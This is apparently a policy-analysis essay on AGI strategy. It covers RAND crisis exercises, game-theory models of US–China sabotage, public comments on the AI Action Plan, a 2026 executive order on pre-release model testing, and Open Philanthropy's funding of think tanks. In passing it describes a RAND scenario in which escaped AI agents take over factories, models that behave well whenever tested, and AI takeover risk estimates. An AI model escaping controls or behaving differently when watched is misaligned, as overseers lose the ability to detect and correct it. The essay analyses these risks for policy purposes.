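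In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two things any good outcome would require: a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough international stability to build that society. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can accept both. But these conditions are so general that a government that accepts them still has to decide whether to buy more chips or slow down.

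CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes, rather than forecasts, that AGI is imminent or already exists. It then considers four situations, ranging from a race that neither China nor the United States has won to a world in which both have AGI. In each, AGI could affect their rivalry through economic growth, control over information, new weapons, loss of control or political upheaval. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically make a country dominant, since the country would still have to apply it at a reasonable cost.

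Some of the paper's nine recommendations would be sensible without AGI, such as talking to China about AI and tracking what the most advanced systems can do. Others depend heavily on its assumption about AGI. For example, the paper recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and hold an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing it. The paper states its assumption openly, but an official who sees only a list of the recommendations could easily mistake the assumption for a forecast.

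### Surviving whatever comes

Officials can also avoid relying on a forecast by preparing for damage whatever its cause. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, borrow this idea from the Cold War. Nuclear rivalry became more stable once each superpower had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, because neither could expect to win by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly hard to knock out, and to develop defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

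Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a commercial argument for the same priority. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have complicated interactions and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a normal part of economic life. By his reasoning, a country's real gain from AI is the benefit minus the cost of the accidents, so a country that adopts AI later but handles failures better could overtake the first adopter. He tests the idea on four futures between radical abundance and cataclysm, in which resilience becomes more valuable as accidents become more serious. That relationship can't hold at extinction, because resilience is worth nothing to a society that has no chance to recover.

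The case for resilience can also depend on a forecast that its supporters don't emphasise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that both build up their defences. He offers this as an alternative to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which countries deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr objects that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack.

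These are strong objections to sabotage, but his own plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, at different times in different fields. He admits that a single dramatic threshold could change everything, so an official who expects a sudden leap knows which part of the plan to distrust.

### A game of sabotage

Analysts can use game theory to study the rivalry between the United States and China without predicting when AGI will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. In a simple version with invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

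| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In Root's model, mutual cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A simple example with the same structure shows why. If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Whatever China does, the United States does better by sabotaging, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore sabotage and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

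He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. The effect of repetition is surprising because in many games it helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later.

Shared danger can change the countries' incentives. Suppose that any sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely and takes 2 points from each country, whoever did it. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now gives a country 2 points, less than the 3 from cooperating, so neither country gains by breaking an agreement. But a country whose rival is already sabotaging gets 0 if it does the same and minus 1 if it doesn't, so mutual sabotage remains stable too. The countries need enough trust to choose cooperation, the better outcome for both. Root similarly concludes that risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions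 for cooperation.

The conclusion here depends on the assumed payoffs, as the conclusion of Carlsmith's report depended on its probabilities. Nobody has measured how much China or the United States would lose from misalignment, and a smaller shared loss would bring back the original dilemma. A memo that included only "sabotage is the equilibrium" would leave out the payoff assumption, which officials might be able to change by convincing both governments that they share the danger.

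### RAND's crisis games

RAND has also run exercises in which participants faced an imaginary crisis, and recorded what they wanted to know. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) justify these exercises in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* by arguing that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to crises. Past crises such as the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the plans of three American presidents, as Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*.

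An exercise lasts two hours and needs ten to sixteen players, who don't have to prepare. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, players acted as senior members of the National Security Council. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and had to advise the president without knowing who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world and started taking over factories.

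The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action around Taiwan. If an AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and the United States could hardly do both. A few measures made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The players also wanted faster analysis of AI systems, backup infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all of which they thought the country lacked.

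In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report a similar split among players in six runs of a different crisis exercise. In the scenario, China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claimed to have reached it and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. The crisis forced them to decide which risk mattered more and how soon to act, questions that option-preserving strategies are meant to leave open.

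The largest published set of games is about the economy. In November 2026, Sytsma and his colleagues reported on 26 games that RAND had run between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The players faced either an economic crisis or a scenario about businesses and civil society. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might not be enough. Sytsma and his colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Their recommendations are for a period in which economic stability, technical control and public trust in institutions might all break down.

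An exercise like this is good for finding missing plans and unclear responsibilities. If experienced officials can't say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the government has a problem whether or not the scenario is likely. An exercise can also show that two sensible plans conflict, as the players found when they wanted both to confront China and to ask for its help.

The games can't show how likely a crisis is. RAND's designers decided that AI agents had escaped, so the players' alarm is no evidence that agents will escape. Similarly, players' worry about jobs in 26 rounds of economic disruption scenarios is no evidence that the disruption will happen. The games also can't show that a response would work, because the designers decide what happens next. Rich Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He also calls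 the sessions "a growing empirical base", which is a fair description of them as evidence about how people make decisions about AGI, but misleading if applied to AGI itself.

It also matters who plays. The four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 places in total, according to Smith and colleagues' table of participants. Current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. The team chose players partly for their interest in AI, so the players' priorities may differ from those of a typical cabinet.

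More runs can reduce the influence of any one group, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds, but they can't remove assumptions that every run shares. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 rounds of a separate game, Intelligence Rising. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risk. Root's equations support similar conclusions, but this agreement is less reassuring because both the game and the equations start with rivals in a race.

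### Is advice for every future too weak for the worst one?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticised a kind of policy his own company had supported. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that many safety advocates had concentrated on measures that "preserve optionality" or give the world a better view of what is coming, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs. He said these measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

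Amodei doesn't think the early caution about legislating was a mistake. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He believes the evidence has changed since then, mainly because his company's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity. He now wants compulsory tests and audits, with the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Like Alstott, he takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. His company is one of the few that could easily afford to comply, so the old objection that licensing protects the largest firms applies to his proposal too.

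People who expect a catastrophe propose much more drastic measures. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says its research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI, if developed this decade, will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". In their view, backup power stations and retraining schemes don't address the main danger. In *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project plan around a single danger. Under their plan, humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

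To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a government can carry on as before, prepare for trouble or halt development, with the following losses.

| Policy | Loss if AI stays manageable | Loss if it turns catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare | 1 | 80 |
| Halt | 30 | 10 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of catastrophe is between about 5 and 29 per cent. Above that range, halting does. With these losses, someone who shared Carlsmith's original estimate would just about choose to prepare, while someone who considered catastrophe likely would halt. An adviser who recommends preparing is therefore taking an unstated position on the probability. Only measures that are worthwhile even in the manageable future avoid this, such as better protection for power grids, which ordinary hackers attack anyway.

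In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, RAND author Cibralic (2026) makes a related argument on moral grounds that catastrophic and irreversible risks should rule some strategies out, rather than simply be weighed against leaders' duty to their own citizens. Leaders can make trade-offs among the strategies that remain. This would prevent a government from accepting a small chance of disaster for everyone in return for a national advantage. But officials would still have to judge which strategies carry that chance, and how small it has to be before they can ignore it.

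Defenders of option-preserving advice can reply that preparation makes stronger action possible later. A government can't enforce a halt if it doesn't know who has the chips, or block a dangerous model if nobody knows how to test one. Amodei's account supports this, because he saw transparency as a way to gather evidence for better-aimed laws. If preparation allowed a government to stop in time, the loss in the catastrophic case might fall from 80 to 20, and preparing would remain the better choice until the chance of catastrophe reached about 74 per cent. It would also cause a far smaller loss than a halt if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

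This reply works only if there is a warning and somebody acts on it. A model that behaves well whenever it is tested might give no clear warning. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may go from an amusing toy to something enormously powerful in less time than that. Some options, such as keeping a model's weights private, also stop being available after a while.

Officials could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what evidence would make them change course, as companies do in if-then commitments. RAND's five questions would be a good place to start, if someone specified what would count as an answer to each. For instance, a successful trial of a method for verifying limits on training would make an agreement on restraint more realistic, while an AI system that repeatedly escaped the best available controls would be a reason to stop waiting.

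Keeping options open also costs money, as Clark emphasises in his newsletter. Clark, whose own company, Anthropic, is developing AI, thinks current American policy mostly resembles RAND's acceleration strategy. He compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes or seatbelts.

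## How memos reach officials and whether they are used

RAND's advice on superintelligence, like any other proposal, has no effect until it reaches someone who can act on it. That person may have 15 minutes to read a brief and two days to make a recommendation. Think tanks reach officials mainly through testimony, private briefings, replies to official requests for comment, and draft legal text. These routes require different work from the writer, and some make it much easier to find out later whether a proposal had any effect.

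### Four ways to deliver a proposal

Testimony requires an invitation or an open call for evidence, and it has to be short. A witness at a hearing must also defend it aloud. For written evidence to the House of Lords, Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers to list their points in bullets, draw a diagram of how the topics connect, and decide which team member will answer follow-up questions. Good organisation doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow the argument, as Senator Romney's complaint at Alstott's hearing showed.

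In a private briefing, officials can ask questions that they might not want to ask in public. Arranging a briefing takes contacts and patience, and the same Cambridge guide tells researchers to keep a database of parliamentarians and their interests. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that campaigned for strict laws against catastrophic AI risks, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Companies get meetings more easily. In a 2026 post called *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the French think tank CeSIA cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Briefings are hard to study because they seldom leave a public record of what anyone said.

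Anybody can answer a request for comment. The White House science office published one in the Federal Register (2025) on 6 February 2025, asking what its AI Action Plan should include, with replies due by 15 March. CAIDP's guide for respondents, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), explains that each could send one reply of at most 15 pages and urges them to make concrete recommendations. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) directs most of its recommendations to named agencies, including one that the Director of National Intelligence map chip-smuggling networks.

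A language model may process a public comment before any person reads it, because federal agencies now use these models to sort comments. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the way a model organises comments shapes what policymakers see. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied greatly with how each government had asked for comments.

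Legal text takes the most work because the author has to choose the statute, define the terms and say who will enforce the law, but an official who likes it can use it almost unchanged. CAIP drafted a licensing law for advanced AI and less ambitious bills on whistleblowers and cybersecurity. It also reported three cases where congressional offices accepted its edits to their own bills.

Copied wording also makes influence easier to trace. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University tracked language across 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions and looked for reused model legislation. A match can show where the wording came from, but not whether legislators would have passed a similar law anyway.

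### What people asked for in the AI Action Plan

The White House received 10,068 comments on the plan. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard study, analysed all of them, including 45 that were read closely. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to label each author's type and up to two of six worldviews. These ranged from accelerationists, who want fast development with few rules, to safety advocates, who worry most about long-term and catastrophic risks. The researchers set aside 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the author's type about 99 per cent of the time and on the worldview about 85 per cent of the time.

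Companies mostly asked for American leadership, more infrastructure and light federal rules that would override state laws. Civil society groups wanted accountability, civil rights protections and redress for people harmed by AI systems. Hardly any company argued for safety rules, with the main exception being Anthropic, which said developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

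The study came out in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it shows what people asked for but not what the government used. Its civil society category is broad enough to include private individuals, trade associations and JPMorgan. The 45 comments the researchers read closely did not include those from IAPS, RAND or CSET.

The labels also reflect how organisations argued, which may differ from their motives. Gemini was instructed to classify comments that stressed export controls or competition with China under "national security hawks". A think tank that supports chip controls because it fears a catastrophe, but argues for them by writing about China, would probably have received that label.

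The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, extracted 4,784 recommendations from comments by 721 organisations in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Think tanks focused more than other organisations on security and export controls. Individuals sent about 93 per cent of all comments, and about 95 per cent of theirs concerned AI and copyright.

### What the plan contained

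The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. According to *AI in every home*, an analysis from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the plan met organisations' common requests for AI education, data centres, energy and cooperation between government and business. It left out a national privacy law, offered almost no guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, and didn't mention copyright. Thousands of people had complained about copyright, so the number of comments on a subject evidently did little to get it into the plan. In *Whose Voice Counts?* (2026), Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues used a computer to compare the topics in the comments with those in the plan, and concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns.

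This doesn't prove that companies' comments changed the plan. Trump had promised to remove barriers to AI before his science office asked for comments. Dinesh, a Georgetown student, tries to rule out coincidence in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* by arguing that agencies must consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to binding regulations, and the plan was advisory. Dinesh has better evidence in a specific request from Meta, which asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres. The plan proposed exploring one. His claim that the plan's support for open models came from Meta is less convincing. He says no other leading AI company discussed the subject, but Carvão and colleagues quote a passage from OpenAI's submission that does.

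Export controls are a better test of think tanks' influence because the plan went against several large companies. Google, OpenAI and Meta had all asked for some form of looser controls, but the plan called for stricter enforcement, as IAPS had.

| What IAPS asked for in March 2025 | What the plan said in July 2025 | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies should help the Bureau of Industry and Security find smuggled chips | The Commerce Department should work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls | Very close |
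| A feasibility study of location checks based on signal delay, and a trial register of chips | Officials should explore location checks on advanced chips | The general idea, without the method or the register |
| A centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test models and write standards, perhaps by restructuring the US AI Safety Institute | Gives such work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Close, but the government had already turned the institute into CAISI |
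| Standards for protecting model weights at RAND's security levels 4 and 5 | Standards for high-security AI data centres | Related, without RAND's levels |
| Export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | No such control | Missing |

The result of a comparison can depend heavily on its date. The government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, a month after IAPS asked it to, and an impact report written in May could have listed this as a success. In July, shortly before it published the plan, the government reversed the decision.

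On the other points, many others made recommendations similar to IAPS's. Anthropic also wanted stronger export controls. IFP found 194 recommendations on the subject, most of them for making the controls stronger or more effective, and the common themes included location features for chips and help from intelligence agencies. IAPS's submission carries a notice that the government may reuse its contents without attribution, so the lack of a citation in the plan doesn't show whether the submission influenced it. IAPS may have supplied the wording, increased support for an already popular idea or had no effect.

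### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Researchers can get around this problem by choosing at random who receives the evidence. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They gave more weight to larger studies, which is encouraging given Vivalt and Coville's finding that officials tend to neglect precision.

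The second experiment measured decisions. Researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were later 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters. Because the mayors were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that research changed policy, which none of the comparisons between memos and laws can provide.

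The result applies best to proposals that resemble a reminder letter. The letters were cheap, a mayor could order them without anyone else's consent, other governments had already tested them, and they brought in money. An AI company choosing a security standard, or an agency adding AI to an existing emergency exercise, is in a fairly similar position. A licensing law is very different because it needs a majority in Congress, will have rich opponents, and has no supporters who can show officials results from places that have already prevented a loss of control.

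A think tank could still use the method. CAIP could have briefed a random half of a set of congressional offices first, then compared the two halves' letters, questions at hearings and support for bills. This could show whether briefings change what politicians do, but not how they affect a single executive order.

Without such experiments, organisations describe their own influence, usually to people whose approval they need. In a case study for the national assessment of British universities' research, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk credited its research and lobbying with making governments and AI businesses pay more attention to existential risk. It also claimed to have changed international norms on publishing AI research (Rios Rojas and colleagues reproduce the summary). The centre can document another achievement, the creation of a parliamentary group on future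 generations, but the changes in attention and norms had many causes. CAIP could list accepted edits and press releases that quoted it, but after CAIP closed, a former staff member conceded that nobody really knew its overall impact.

### Is advocacy scarcer than research?

CAIP closed when it ran out of money. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, has since argued that the field produces far more research than it delivers. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in AI governance, and estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. In his view, good proposals don't spread unless somebody explains them in person, turns them into bills and keeps following up.

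The CeSIA post makes a similar case and estimates that the United States has 3.6 researchers per advocate. Its author, who admits to a stake in the matter, thinks most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. The post counts 40 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Politicians tend to act after hearing the same idea from several independent people, so work that seems redundant to researchers, who value new ideas, may still help persuade a minister.

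*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also lists measures that experts have recommended for years and governments haven't required. One is gene synthesis screening, which is still not mandatory although the Action Plan endorsed it. The post argues that political will could remove most of the risk of an AI takeover. It cites estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the risk would be about 45 per cent if the world carried on much as it is now, and about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction.

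Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A ratio of three researchers to one advocate may be too high or too low, because any number of advocates can use one good legal definition. The post also cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, a method known to work unusually well, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that policymakers need many conversations, but the result could also mean that conversations don't achieve much.

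Advocates also need sound proposals. The strong agreement in Greenblatt's estimate would require countries to verify each other's compliance, and RAND still lists verification among the technologies that governments should pay to develop. Advocacy can spread a bad threshold or a premature claim, such as Alstott's about biological weapons, as efficiently as a sound one. Once a legislature has passed a law, it may not return to the subject for years.

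The two camps are closer than the titles of their posts suggest. The CeSIA post still recommends more research on open questions. The worst shortage may be of work between a paper and a campaign, such as draft clauses, cost estimates and options that an official could present to a minister. Researchers get little credit for this work, and advocates can't do it without technical help.

### The order of June 2026

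By early 2026, advocates of government testing had spent a year facing an administration that opposed most AI regulation. Anthropic then developed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company limited who could use it. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported on 6 May that the White House was considering an executive order on testing advanced models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directed the National Economic Council, said companies should release such models only after they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration implied that models would need a licence. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

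Under the draft officials then negotiated, companies could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Commerce and the intelligence agencies fought over who would run the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported the system, and executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing on 21 May when Trump called it off. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

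Trump also faced pressure from the other side. That week more than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models first.

Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that early access had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The Commerce Secretary would also work through the director of NIST, which an earlier draft did not mention. In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days precede a model's release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, which may come before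 its public release. The order also says that nothing in its frontier-model section authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance". This partly met Sacks's first objection, but the order can't fully meet his second, because a later president can replace it, as Trump replaced Biden's.

The new order has less legal force than the 2023 order, but officials could learn more under it. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests. Trump's lets companies refuse to take part, but if they agree, government experts can examine the model themselves. Alstott had asked for outside assessment and also for a power to hold models back, which the new order does not provide.

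The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the system could fail. Important developers might decline to take part, the government might define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Officials also had only 60 days to build the classified test and decide how capable a model had to be to count. This supports the case for research, because policymakers were ready to act before they had the measurements they needed.

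### Had memos kept the ideas ready?

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of when proposals are taken up in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists work on proposals for years, often with no problem in the news to attach them to. Occasionally a crisis or a change of government opens a "policy window", and people with a proposal ready can attach it to a problem that is suddenly getting attention. The window soon closes, so there is little time to develop a new proposal. If Kingdon is right, a memo that officials ignore may still be useful later.

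Some of the evidence fits this account well. In March 2025, IAPS asked for classified test environments and for a federal contact point to arrange "voluntary testing of dual-use foundation models", a term from the order that Trump had revoked two months earlier. It argued that building such systems early would give the administration more options later. Fifteen months later, Trump's order set up voluntary access and a classified testing process. Mythos's skill at hacking explains why the White House acted in 2026, but not why it chose this design for a testing programme.

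However, a single consultation drew 4,784 recommendations, so officials could have chosen nearly any policy and some think tank could have claimed to have thought of it first. The proposals that failed are more informative, because they show that having a proposal ready was not enough to get it adopted. Anthropic had asked for compulsory testing, CAIP had drafted a licensing law, and Bannon's group wanted the government to approve models. All three proposals were available when the opportunity came, but the White House chose the voluntary version, which was then weakened after a few telephone calls.

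The idea had also survived inside government. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, making it CAISI, but the institute kept testing models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had just made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. An official who wanted a template for the new order could have found one in the Commerce Department without reading a think tank's submission. Think tanks may deserve some credit for the continued testing, since IAPS was among those that had urged the administration to keep the institute's functions.

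AI companies' existing practices probably influenced the order's details. The order lets developers and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. Anthropic was already sharing Mythos with a small group of companies so they could protect their software, and OpenAI had a "trusted access" programme for GPT-5.5. Both arrangements resemble that part of the order more closely than IAPS's recommendations do.

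The government also went further than its order. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. These were among the strongest controls American officials had placed on any AI model, and officials imposed them by directly pressuring one company during a scare.

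Events were therefore the main reason the government acted and narrowed its attention to cyberattacks. Earlier proposals and agreements probably made voluntary testing the obvious response, but no public document connects the order to a particular memo. IAPS had advised giving AI developers a single main contact so that they wouldn't have to navigate many agencies, but the order put three departments in charge of the new system and told them to consult several others.

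## Who pays for the work and which risks it leaves out

Specialists who refine a proposal for years before any official wants it need funding. Open Philanthropy has often provided it at RAND, CSET, GovAI, IAPS and CNAS. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways of helping others. Many in the movement consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Critics think this shared donor has given Washington a lopsided view of AI.

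### The grants

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Founding the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Continuing its work |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on potential risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
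| RAND | 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities |

The figures up to May 2023 come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Those for October 2023 and 2024 come from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and related pages. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces the donor's description of the latest gift. According to the Washington Examiner, the two grants to CSET total $97 million and paid for nearly all of its early work.

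Open Philanthropy also made several grants to CNAS, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI. It has supported GovAI and IAPS too, both far smaller than RAND. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to work in government and at think tanks. Politico found that by October 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at RAND and CSET.

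The sums have grown very quickly since Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about as much as it gave to all causes in 2025, including malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare. As recently as March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. Much of the money pays for technical research, so these totals greatly overstate what policy work receives.

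### Gifts at the president's discretion

An ordinary research grant pays for a specific project. In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 to complete a report on legalising marijuana in Vermont, which a state law required by the following January (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*). The Gates Foundation's *RAND Corporation* (2025) describes a similar $2.3 million grant to study how automatic enrolment policies affect students' achievement.

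Open Philanthropy made most of its recent gifts to RAND "to be spent at the discretion of" Jason Matheny, RAND's president. It gave up the right to approve each study and relied on him to choose the projects. It already knew Matheny, having paid for most of his work at CSET. In explaining one of the 2024 gifts, Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his work there, at an intelligence research agency and in the White House.

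Discretionary gifts make it harder for a donor to steer a particular report, but also harder for readers to find out who paid for it. RAND's AI reports usually carry a general note that philanthropic gifts and RAND's own income supported the work, and refer readers to a list of donors. Once several gifts have gone into one fund, nobody outside RAND can match a memo to a donor. Audiences often learn even less about who funded the work behind testimony. House rules require outside witnesses to disclose federal grants and money from foreign governments, but not gifts from American foundations. The Senate, where Alstott testified, has no such disclosure rule covering all its committees.

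David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", referring to the Horizon fellows. A visitor to a senator's office would have had no reason to suspect the fellows' connection to Open Philanthropy. Buchanan's White House post raised a different issue, because Georgetown went on paying his salary. The government reimbursed the university every month, so CSET's donor wasn't paying a White House adviser.

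### Who chooses the questions

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, accused Open Philanthropy of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". On this view, a donor can influence policy by deciding which subjects have well-paid experts, without changing any of the experts' conclusions.

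Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND mostly came from a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. A later call for governance proposals, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, lists "the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among its target risks. This closely resembles Carlsmith's fifth premise, which he wrote while working for Open Philanthropy. A researcher who wanted to study racial bias in hiring software would probably have had to look for money elsewhere.

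RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing "our analysis or outcomes". RAND's publications support him. The red-team study found that chatbots didn't help people plan biological attacks, and Vermeer rejected a halt to AI development after studying extinction. But the criticism is about the choice of research questions, which Hiday's reply doesn't cover. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, addressed that criticism more directly, saying that CSET has "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations. CSET's many papers on chip factories and the AI workforce make this believable, although Open Philanthropy may have been happy with those subjects too.

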